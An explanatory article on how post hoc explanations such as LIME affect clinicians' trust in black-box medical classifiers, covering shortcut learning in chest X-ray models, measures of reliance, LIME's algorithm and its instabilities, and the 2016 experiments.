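# How explanations of black-box medical classifiers affect clinicians' trust: the 2016 LIME study and later evidence

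## Medical classifiers, explanations and what is meant by trust

A medical classifier is a computer program that uses data about a patient, such as an X-ray or blood tests, to assign the patient to a category, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", usually with a probability. Many of the most accurate classifiers give no reasons for their answers. Other software can add reasons afterwards, in the hope that doctors who see them will accept the classifier's right answers and doubt its wrong ones. Experiments that test whether doctors do so rely on several distinctions that people often don't make when they talk about "trust" and "explanation".

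### A chest X-ray classifier

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. A neural network is a program whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. The researchers divided labelled X-rays by patient, using 70% of the patients to adjust the parameters, 10% to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and the remaining 20% to test the network. A classifier's score on cases kept back for testing is called its held-out accuracy. Zech and colleagues measured it by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the classifier ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

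The network was trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Much of the difference came from the hospitals rather than the patients' lungs. 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. A network can recognise the hospital from an X-ray almost without error, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

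Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the disease rates. The AUC was 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana when both hospitals had equal rates. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the other hospital, the AUC rose to 0.899 on held-out images but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a pattern, like the hospital's token, that predicts the answer in the training data but not in the real world.

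Accuracy on held-out cases cannot reveal a shortcut that also works on those cases. Testing at another hospital helps, but DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, warned that some shortcuts, such as patient positioning, can work there too. Chest drains are a well-known shortcut. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often contain one. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier classifier with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The patients without drains are the ones who still need the diagnosis. Pedersen and colleagues also found signs of shortcuts in MedCLIP, a newer model trained on both X-rays and medical text, although some of their drain labels were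 wrong.

Nobody can find such a problem by reading the network's parameters. The network that Zech and colleagues used has 6,963,081 of them, and a radiologist could not tell from a list which part of the image decided the answer. A black box is a classifier whose inner workings its user cannot follow.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts a 1990s pneumonia project that is the standard illustration of why a doctor may want reasons as well as an accuracy figure. The project tried to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each feature one weight.

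A third kind of program, less accurate but readable, produced a list of rules. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true of the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the rule was dangerous as a guide to who could safely go home. A test on held-out patients would not have revealed the danger, because the asthmatic patients among them had received the same intensive care.

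The project team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and decided against using them. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried about what else the networks might have learned. In the paper's example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might then predict lower risk for pregnant patients. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

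Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features for each, and fitted a model that is both accurate and readable. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g converts it to a scale where contributions add up, and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid for a pair of features. A doctor can look at every curve. The model reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression on the same data, and it again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. The remedy was to delete or redraw that term. The curves also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected that earlier and more aggressive care explained this too.

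### Explanations and their qualities

Caruana's model needs no separate explanation, because its user can read the model itself. For a black box, the usual substitute is a post hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after the prediction. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), is one such procedure. It produces a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a weight for its share in the prediction. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. For images, the weights usually appear as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map.

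An explanation like this can be good in at least three ways. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model does. Alignment is how well it agrees with what the user already knows about the domain. Explanation correctness is how far its statements are clinically true, regardless of what the model did. Some papers call faithfulness "fidelity" and alignment "meaningfulness". In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) measured explanation correctness separately by having three radiologists rate it on a seven-point scale. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) also distinguish what is true in an explanation from what the user expected it to contain.

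A patient might have pneumonia low in the left lung, where the heart hides most of it on an X-ray. A classifier could correctly label the image "pneumonia", but only because of a metal token in the corner.

- A heat map that lights up the token is faithful. It has neither alignment nor explanation correctness, since no doctor regards a token as a sign of pneumonia, and it is not one.
- A sentence reporting a white patch in the right lung has only alignment. Such a patch is a textbook sign and the reason sounds familiar, but this patient's right lung is clear and the classifier made no use of it.
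- A sentence reporting a faint shadow behind the heart has only explanation correctness. The shadow is real and it is the pneumonia. The classifier did not use it, though, and a junior doctor who has learned to look for patches in the open lung would not expect it there.

An experienced radiologist might well expect the shadow, so alignment depends on the reader. The prediction is correct in every case, so a correct prediction is not evidence of a good explanation.

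DeGrave and colleagues found that saliency maps for their COVID-19 classifiers often highlighted the corner letters that mark a patient's left or right side. To check whether the classifiers relied on these markers, they swapped them between an image with COVID-19 and one without. This changed the classifiers' output more than swapping random patches of the same size did. The maps were valuable because they highlighted something that made no clinical sense, which exposed the fault. An explanation that gave a familiar clinical reason the model never used would have concealed it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on programs that process language, suggests that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

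### Trust and reliance

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. A radiologist can have either kind of trust without the other. She may trust a classifier in general but reject its answer on a blurred film. She may also accept a classifier's diagnosis of pneumonia because she can see the pneumonia herself, even though she would not want that classifier in her hospital.

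A second distinction is between stated trust, the confidence users say they have in a model, and reliance, the extent to which their decisions follow its advice. *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of how people use automatic systems, holds that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand completely. However, stated trust and reliance do not always match. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people may rate a system highly because it tends to agree with them, and that people who distrust a system may have to rely on it anyway. Papenmeier and colleagues also found a gap between stated trust and behaviour.

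Clinicians can trust a classifier too much as well as too little. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) distinguishes warranted from unwarranted trust and notes that the wrong level of trust leads people either to misuse a system or to leave it unused. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke et al., 2024) concludes that too much trust in wrong advice can harm clinical accuracy, just as distrust of correct advice can. Suppose a classifier is right in 80 of 100 cases. A doctor who trusts it completely accepts every answer and is right 80 times. A doctor who trusts it less, accepting the 80 right answers but correctly overruling 12 of the 20 wrong ones, is right 92 times.

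The aim is for doctors' trust to match the model's reliability. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. A doctor who knows that a model is right 80% of the time still cannot tell which of its answers are wrong, and an explanation would have to help with that.

### How researchers measure them

Researchers most often measure stated trust with questionnaires, in which participants rate how far they agree with a statement about the system, typically on a five- or seven-point scale. Most of the ten clinician studies that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed used some kind of rating scale. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed 82 user studies in healthcare and found that 31 measured trust. They listed only two under reliance, though ten others recorded how far users' answers or views moved towards the system's. Researchers can use ratings to tell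 whether an explanation raised trust, but not whether that trust was warranted.

To measure reliance, researchers usually have participants answer alone, show them the system's advice, and let them answer again. The simplest score is the agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses it alongside the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the participant changed to the system's answer. Neither score accounts for whether the advice was right.

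Suppose a doctor judges whether each of 20 X-rays shows pneumonia, and a classifier's advice is right on 14 of them. Her final answer matches the advice on 17 of the 20, an agreement fraction of 85%. Agreement is this high partly because she followed wrong advice in 5 of 6 cases (83% overreliance). She also rejected right advice in 2 of 14 cases (14% underreliance).

Her first answers also matter, because she may already have agreed with some of the advice before seeing it. Suppose she was at first wrong on 6 of the 14 X-rays with right advice, and switched to the right answer on 4. Her relative AI reliance, the share of these errors that she corrected after seeing the advice, is 4/6, or 0.67. Suppose she was also right at first on 5 of the 6 X-rays with wrong advice, but kept her answer on only one. Her relative self-reliance, the share of these right answers that she kept, is 1/5, or 0.2.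 The advice led her to correct four mistakes and make four new ones, so she had 13 right answers both before and after it.

Losses of this kind happen to specialists. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a program's estimate in view. The experts abandoned an initially correct judgement after wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Few studies test specialists, at least in general research on reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis selected, 20 used lay people or crowd workers.

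When the answer is a number and not a category, researchers can measure how far a person moved. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a doctor first puts a patient's risk at 40%, the program's estimate is 80%, and she settles on 60%, the weight is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5, because she moved half of the way to the advice. A weight of 0 means that she kept her first estimate, and 1 means that she adopted the advice. If she had dropped to 30%, the weight would be −0.25, because she moved away from the advice. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, since the divisor is then zero. Some researchers cut off values below 0 and above 1, which can hide strong reactions. Rosbach and colleagues cite a typical average of about 0.3 for advice in general, and an average of about 0.54 for general practitioners who judged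 cancer risk with a program's help.

A weight of 0.5, like the agreement fraction, is neither good nor bad in itself. If the patient's true risk was 75%, the move from 40% to 60% cut the doctor's error from 35 percentage points to 15, but if it was 45%, the same move raised her error from 5 points to 15. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that scores for trust, reliance and accuracy on the program's own task can be useful in simple settings, but overlook some ways such systems fail to benefit patients and some ways clinicians use them well.

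## How LIME explains one prediction

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It is model-agnostic because it needs only the classifier's outputs, not its parameters. It is local because each explanation covers one case and inputs similar to it. A classifier with millions of parameters may follow no simple rule overall, but Ribeiro and colleagues expected that a short weighted sum could often approximate it well around a single case.

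### The algorithm

LIME first divides the case into parts that a person can understand, each of which can be present or absent. In a patient record, these might be symptoms. In a text they are the distinct words, and in an image they are superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. The classifier itself may use less readable inputs, such as raw pixel values. LIME represents a case x with d parts as x′, a row of d ones showing that every part is present.

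Next, LIME makes altered copies of the case by switching off parts at random. A word that is off disappears from the text, and a superpixel that is off turns grey or takes on its own average colour. Every copy has two forms: z is the altered text or image, and z′ is the matching row of ones and zeros. LIME gives each z to the classifier f and records f(z), the probability of the class that the explanation is about. By default the software makes 5,000 copies of a text, as Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) report in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, and 1,000 copies of an image, as Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) report in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*

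Copies that resemble the original count for more. The weight of a copy is

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D(x, z) is the distance between the copy and the original. The original has a distance of 0 and a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as the distance grows. Researchers call πₓ the kernel and σ its width. With a small σ only the closest copies matter, and with a large σ all copies count almost equally.

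Finally, LIME fits a simple model g, the surrogate, to the classifier's answers. The explanation ξ(x) is the solution of

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here G is the family of simple models that LIME may choose from, and "argmin" means the member of that family for which the sum is smallest. L measures how badly g imitates f near the case, and Ω(g) measures how complicated g is. Ribeiro and colleagues allowed for other families, such as decision trees, but used linear models:

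g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + … + w_d z′_d

Each part has one weight, and w₀ is a constant. For L they used the weighted squared loss,

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

For each copy, LIME squares the difference between the classifier's output and the surrogate's, and multiplies the result by the copy's weight. It then adds up these weighted squares for all the copies.

Ω(g) keeps the explanation short. It is zero if at most K parts have a non-zero weight and infinite otherwise, which rules out longer explanations. Finding the best K parts exactly could require comparing an enormous number of combinations, so LIME uses an approximation that the paper calls K-LASSO. The lasso is a form of regression that adds the penalty λ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) to the loss. When λ is large, every weight is zero. As λ falls, parts gain non-zero weights, and LIME stops when K of them have one. It then drops the penalty,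 which would have shrunk the weights, and fits the K parts again by least squares. The user sees the K parts with their weights, or the superpixels with the largest weights.

### The flu example

Ribeiro and colleagues gave no formula for the model in their flu illustration, but an invented one shows how the method works:

f = 0.30 + 0.25s + 0.10h + 0.20sh − 0.15n

s, h and n equal 1 when the record contains "sneeze", "headache" and "no fatigue" respectively, and 0 when LIME has switched that entry off. The term 0.20sh adds to the score only when both "sneeze" and "headache" are present. A patient with all three entries scores 0.70. LIME has no access to the formula, but three entries allow only eight versions of the record, so it can query the model on all of them.

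| Sneeze | Headache | No fatigue | Parts off | Flu probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.30 |

Suppose first that all eight rows count equally. The best weight for sneezing is then the average probability in the four rows with sneezing minus the average in the four rows without it: 0.625 − 0.275 = 0.35. The same calculation gives 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.20 for headache and 0.375 − 0.525 = −0.15 for no fatigue.

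If the kernel is very narrow, rows with two or three parts off have almost no influence compared with rows that have one part off. That leaves four rows, which a linear model with a constant and three weights can match exactly. Each part's weight is the fall in probability when only that part is removed: 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45 for sneezing, 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 for headache, and 0.70 − 0.85 = −0.15 for no fatigue.

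The same patient and model have two explanations because of the joint term. This patient has a headache, so removing sneezing would lower the model's output by both the 0.25 for sneezing and the 0.20 for the combination. Headache is present in only half of the eight rows, so the average effect of sneezing includes only half of the 0.20. "No fatigue" has no joint term and keeps the same weight in both explanations. Both calculations are correct, but 0.45 is the effect of sneezing for this patient, while 0.35 is the average effect over her and seven altered versions of her.

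Intermediate widths give intermediate weights. If D² is the number of parts that are off, the weight is 0.25 + 0.20p for sneezing and 0.10 + 0.20p for headache, where p = 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)).

| Kernel width σ | Sneeze | Headache | No fatigue | Surrogate's probability for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.69 |
| Close to 0 | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.15 | 0.70 |

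The last column shows that with a wide kernel, the surrogate can also fail to match the prediction it is meant to explain. If the explanation were limited to two features (K = 2), K-LASSO would drop "no fatigue" at any of these widths because its weight is the smallest in size, and the doctor would see only evidence in favour of flu.

### SP-LIME: choosing cases to represent the model

A user deciding whether to trust the whole model needs more than one explanation but doesn't have time to read thousands. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added SP-LIME (SP for "submodular pick"), which selects a few cases whose explanations together cover the most important features.

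SP-LIME runs LIME on every case in a collection and puts the sizes of the weights, without their signs, in a table W. Wᵢⱼ is the size of the weight of feature j in the explanation of case i. The overall importance of a feature is

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

so a feature that helps to explain many cases is important. The coverage of a set of cases V is the total importance of all the features that appear in at least one of their explanations:

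c(V, W, I) = Σⱼ 1[Wᵢⱼ > 0 for some i in V] · Iⱼ

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each feature counts once, however many of the chosen cases contain it, so a second case with the same explanation adds no coverage. The user sets a budget B, the number of cases she is willing to read, and SP-LIME looks for the set of B cases with the highest coverage.

An exact search is again too slow for large collections, so SP-LIME chooses cases greedily. It starts with the case that has the highest coverage, then repeatedly adds the case that increases total coverage the most. A known theorem guarantees that this reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

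Suppose that four patients have these explanations, with every weight equal to 1 for simplicity:

- Patient A: sneeze, headache
- Patient B: sneeze, headache, cough
- Patient C: sneeze, cough
- Patient D: rash, fever

Sneezing appears three times, so its importance is √3, or 1.73. Headache and cough have an importance of 1.41 each, and rash and fever have 1 each. SP-LIME picks patient B first because B has the highest coverage, 4.56. Patients A and C then add nothing, since B already covers their symptoms, while D adds 2. If the user is shown two explanations, they are B and D, even though D has the lowest coverage of the four on its own.

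The procedure suits text better than images because the word "cough" is the same feature in every record, while a superpixel in one X-ray has no counterpart in the next. Ribeiro and colleagues left that problem open. With a small budget, the procedure can also easily miss a shortcut that affects only a few patients, because such a shortcut has low importance.

### Reasons that LIME cannot express

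Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits, one of which is that the parts LIME uses in an explanation may be unable to express the model's reason. Their example is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No list of superpixels can convey the tone, because it belongs to the whole picture. A chest X-ray classifier that relied on overall exposure or the patient's position would pose the same difficulty.

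The other limit is that a classifier may be far from linear even close to the case. For example, a model might predict a salt imbalance from two drugs with opposite effects, giving a probability of 0.8 to patients on either drug alone and 0.2 to patients on both or neither. If all four combinations are weighted equally, the surrogate gives each drug a weight of zero and predicts 0.5 for everyone. The explanation then lists neither drug, although the two together fully determine the model's prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that LIME can at least measure how well the surrogate fits the copies and show this to the user. In the drug example, the surrogate is wrong by 0.3 on every copy, which would be a clear warning.

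Garreau and Mardaoui's analysis of images adds some less obvious cases. In the software they studied, each superpixel is off with probability 1/2. They proved that, for a very wide kernel and many copies, the weight of superpixel j approaches

2 × (E[f(z) | z′ⱼ = 1] − E[f(z)])

where E[f(z)] is the classifier's average answer over all copies and the other term is its average over copies in which superpixel j is on. The formula also reproduces the flu weights. For sneezing it gives 2 × (0.625 − 0.45) = 0.35.

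One consequence is that LIME can give a superpixel less weight when it contains only part of an object. Garreau and Mardaoui considered a detector that outputs 1 if a complete shape is visible and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies in one superpixel, that superpixel gets a weight of about 1. If p superpixels share it, each gets about 1/2^(p−1). For a lung nodule detector of this kind, LIME would give a weight of about 1 to a superpixel containing the whole nodule, but only about 0.25 to each of three superpixels that share it.

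The replacement colour can also make LIME miss a reason for the prediction. Garreau and Mardaoui noted that an important superpixel can get a weight near zero if its replacement looks much like the original. By default, LIME switches off a superpixel by filling it with its own average colour, so a uniformly white area of lung would stay white. The classifier's prediction would hardly change, even if it had based a diagnosis of pneumonia entirely on that area.

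The explanation therefore depends heavily on how the software divides the image. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, compared several methods of division on biological images and found that the parts LIME marked as relevant varied strongly between them. The parts marked using Quick-Shift, the default method, matched the areas a human had marked least well. A poor match does not prove an explanation wrong, however, because the classifier might have used areas that the human left unmarked. *LIMEcraft* (2021) describes automatic superpixels as unsafe for many medical images, because the division ignores what the image shows and is sensitive to noise. It lets users draw the patches by hand instead. This could give a skin lesion a sensible outline, but it also makes the explanation depend on which areas the user chose to outline.

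### Kernel width and bins

In the flu example, only the size of the weights changed, but a different kernel width can also remove a feature from an explanation or reverse the sign of its weight.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analysed a simplified version of LIME for tables of numbers. They tested it on a model that used only two of its ten features, f = 10x₁ − 10x₂. With a kernel width of 1, LIME identified the right two features and gave the other eight almost no weight. However, it gave x₁ and x₂ very different weights, about 11.4 and −4.1, even though their effects in the model are equally strong. When the researchers changed the width to 0.53 for the same model, the weight of x₂ vanished, so the explanation omitted one of the two features the model used.

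The released software measures distance differently. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg showed that, with enough copies, the width does not affect the weights this software gives when explaining a linear model. But with a non-linear model trained on wine data, some weights changed sign as the width varied, so the same feature could count for or against a prediction depending on the width. Mardaoui and Garreau found the same in text. In one document, the word "came" had a negative weight at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, which includes the default of 0.25.

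Nobody has found a generally accepted rule for choosing the width. Garreau and von Luxburg considered the default for tables satisfactory because it is wide enough to avoid the region where weights vanish or change sign. Mardaoui and Garreau thought the default for text unsatisfactory in many respects but knew of no principled alternative. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists the choice of width and neighbourhood as a significant problem, especially with many features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that "local" is a modelling assumption about which altered inputs should represent similar cases and that different kernels give different attributions.

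When LIME explains an image, the "local" region can include copies that differ greatly from the original. An image with 100 superpixels typically loses about 50 of them in each copy, and a copy with fewer than ten missing is practically impossible. At the default width, a copy with half its superpixels missing still has a weight of about 0.5. The explanation of an X-ray therefore depends mostly on how the classifier responds to X-rays that are half blotted out, which do not occur in patients and were not in its training data. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) raises a similar objection about tissue images, where unrealistic copies limit what a biologist can learn from the explanation.

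When a feature is a number, such as age, rather than a symptom that is present or absent, LIME sorts its values into bins, by default four with equal numbers of patients. Age then counts as present in a copy if the copy's age falls in the same bin as the patient's. This makes the explanations easy to read, such as "age between 60 and 80 raises the risk". But Garreau and von Luxburg showed that two patients who share all their bins get the same explanation, apart from random variation, even if the model gives them different risks. LIME also draws each feature separately, ignoring any correlation between them, so a copy may combine the height of a tall adult with the weight of a small child.

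Changing only the number of bins can reduce a feature's weight to zero. For a linear model, LIME's weight for a feature is the model's true coefficient times the difference between the average value in the patient's bin and the mean of the other bins' averages. Suppose that patients' ages are spread evenly between 20 and 100, and that a model adds 0.01 to the risk for every year. With four bins, the average age in a 62-year-old patient's bin is 70, and the averages in the others are 30, 50 and 90, with a mean of 56.7. The weight for her age is 0.01 × 13.3, or about 0.13. With five bins, her bin has an average of 60, and the others have averages of 28, 44, 76 and 92, whose mean is also 60, so the weight is zero. In an experiment with a ten-feature linear model, Garreau and von Luxburg found that all ten weights fell to nearly zero when they used five bins instead of four.

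### Different answers from repeated runs

Two runs of LIME on the same patient can give different explanations, even with every setting fixed. The flu example avoided this because LIME could query all eight copies. But 30 features have more than a billion combinations, and LIME tries a few thousand at random. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) calls explanations stable when repeated runs under the same conditions give statistically equal results, which they often do not.

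*S-LIME* (2021) tested LIME on breast cancer data, using a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees (500 in this case). The experiment explained the prediction for one randomly selected case 100 times, each time using 1,000 altered copies of the case and listing five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and the rest of the list varied between runs. A doctor who ran LIME twice could therefore have seen two different sets of reasons for the same prediction.

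Some of the variation comes from the random copies and some from the lasso, which increases the chance of selecting an irrelevant feature. When two features have nearly equal weights and only one place is left on the list, small random differences decide which the user sees.

Ribeiro and colleagues expected the kernel to make LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise", but experiments in *GLIME* (2023) showed that when the kernel was narrow, removing the weighting made LIME more stable. With a narrow kernel, most copies are too far from the original to count, so the fit depends on the few that happen to be close. This is consistent with Garreau and Mardaoui's theoretical result that the number of copies sufficient to guarantee a stable explanation rises steeply as the kernel narrows and as the number of superpixels grows. Users face a trade-off, because a narrow kernel keeps the explanation close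 to the patient's case but makes its weights noisier.

### Repairs

The simplest way to reduce random variation is to make more copies, but it is hard to know in advance how many are enough. *S-LIME* estimates the number during the run. *GLIME* draws copies close to the case from the start, rather than making them everywhere and then discounting the distant ones. Its explanations were stable with only 200 to 400 copies.

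Another variant, DLIME, makes no random copies. It groups the training cases into clusters and fits the surrogate to real cases near the one being explained. Repeated runs then agree, but *OptiLIME* (2020) points out that the surrogate may imitate the model badly where there are few training cases. For a patient with a rare condition, for example, DLIME could give the same wrong explanation on every run. OptiLIME itself keeps the random copies and chooses a kernel width that balances stability against how closely the surrogate fits the model.

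Other repairs replace the linear surrogate. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) proposes a non-linear one, HF-LIME. On several datasets, including one on diabetes, its local error was lower than LIME's and varied less. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a tree-like model, and *ABLE* (2025) builds its local models from adversarial pairs, which are inputs that differ only slightly but that the classifier labels differently. A more flexible surrogate could handle the two drugs in the earlier example, whose effects depend on each other. But it may be harder to read, because a doctor can take in a list of five weights faster than a set of branching rules.

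Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, kept the short linear list but required the surrogate to match the model's prediction exactly for the case being explained. They compared their methods with LIME on neural networks trained on 16 datasets, with ten cases from each. LIME used 5,000 altered copies of each case and five weights per explanation, and its surrogate did not exactly match the network's prediction in any of the 160 cases. With predictions on a scale from −1 to 1, the average gap ranged from 0.026 on a dataset of medical charges to 0.783 on another. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, the gap was above 1, more than half the distance between the two classes.

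Using more copies does not close this gap, because the surrogate's shape causes it. The equally weighted flu explanation already used every possible copy but still gave 0.65 for a patient the model scored at 0.70.

Koriche and colleagues also tested whether an explanation holds for similar cases. They counted how often the network gave a different label to altered cases that the surrogate scored the same as the original. On heart disease data, this happened about 12% of the time with LIME and 7% with their exact method. LIME did worse on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. Yet LIME's average error over all the altered cases was often slightly lower, since it did not have to match the original exactly.

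The added condition has a drawback in the flu example too. If the equally weighted surrogate must pass through 0.70, the best weights become 0.375 for sneezing, 0.225 for headache and −0.125 for no fatigue. This corrects the total but makes the weight for no fatigue wrong, when it had been exactly right at −0.15.

Choosing between the repairs is difficult. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) catalogued almost 50 variants, several of them for medical data such as heart signals. About half had no public code. Many papers compared their variant only with the original LIME, so there is little evidence about which repair works best. A hospital that uses LIME can at least record how it produced each explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* recommends reporting the kernel width, the method of dividing the image and the sampling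 settings.

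## What Ribeiro and colleagues tested in 2016

The 2016 paper reports six experiments. Three used simulated users, and the other three used crowd workers or graduate students. The classifiers sorted product reviews, newsgroup posts, and photographs of huskies and wolves. No clinicians took part, and none of the data were medical.

### Simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues used 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, which classifiers had to label as positive or negative. They first tested whether LIME lists the words a model actually uses. This required models whose important words they could identify directly, so they trained a decision tree and a logistic regression, each limited to at most ten words per review. LIME also listed ten words for each prediction. Its recall, the share of the truly important words that appeared on its list, was above 90% for both models and both sets of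 reviews.

This was a fairly easy test because the models used few words and LIME made 15,000 altered copies of each review, three times the software's default for text. A neural network with millions of parameters has no list of true reasons to compare with the explanation.

The second experiment simulated trust in single predictions. The researchers declared a random 25% of the words untrustworthy, as if the user knew they were irrelevant. They counted a prediction as trustworthy if deleting all those words from the review did not change it. The simulated user saw only the explanation. With LIME, the user subtracted the weights of any untrustworthy words in the explanation and rejected the prediction if this changed the surrogate's prediction. Suppose the surrogate gives a review a 0.70 probability of being positive, and 0.25 of that comes from the untrustworthy word "Tuesday". Without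 it, the score is 0.45, below one half, so the user rejects the prediction.

The researchers compared LIME with three other ways of choosing ten words. "Parzen" approximates the whole model and takes the words with the steepest gradients. "Greedy" keeps removing the word that contributes most until the prediction changes, and "random" picks words at random. They scored each method by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of trusted predictions that deserved trust and the share of predictions deserving trust that the user trusted. The table gives the range of scores across four types of classifier, with 100 as a perfect score.

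| Method | Book reviews | DVD reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.6–14.8 | 14.2–14.5 |
| Greedy | 45.0–53.7 | 46.6–58.1 |
| Parzen | 84.0–94.3 | 81.7–94.2 |
| LIME | 94.5–96.7 | 91.8–96.6 |

Greedy and random explanations scored lowest partly because of the test's rules. They have no weights to subtract, so the simulated user rejected a prediction whenever even one untrustworthy word appeared in its explanation. If a quarter of all words are untrustworthy, a random list of ten avoids them only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), so the user rejects nearly every prediction. Parzen is the fairer comparison, and LIME's lead over it was much smaller.

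In the third experiment, the simulated user chose between two models. The researchers added ten artificial features to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 20% of the reviews of one class and 10% of the other, which made it look informative. In the test data, each appeared in 10% of the reviews of both classes, so it no longer helped predict the class. The researchers then trained pairs of random forests until they found two whose validation accuracy differed by no more than 0.1% but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%. The simulated user read a few explanations, marked any artificial features in them as untrustworthy, and chose the model with fewer predictions that depended on those features. Over 800 runs, the user picked the better model more often with LIME explanations of cases selected by SP-LIME than with any other method tested. The advantage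 over LIME explanations of randomly selected cases was greatest when the user saw only a few cases.

A simulated user recognises every bad word and always draws the right conclusion from it, so the three experiments tested whether the explanations contained the information a user would need. The experiments with human participants examined whether people would use that information.

### Crowd workers and two text classifiers

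The next task was to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. A classifier trained on these posts classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The word came from the message headers and has nothing to do with religion, so there is no reason to expect it on a web page about atheism.

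Ribeiro and colleagues removed many such features from the posts and trained a second classifier of the same type. To test how well both classifiers worked outside these posts, they collected 819 web pages for each class.

| Classifier | Held-out newsgroup posts | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone relying on the usual test would choose the first classifier, which did little better on the web pages than the 50% expected from guessing.

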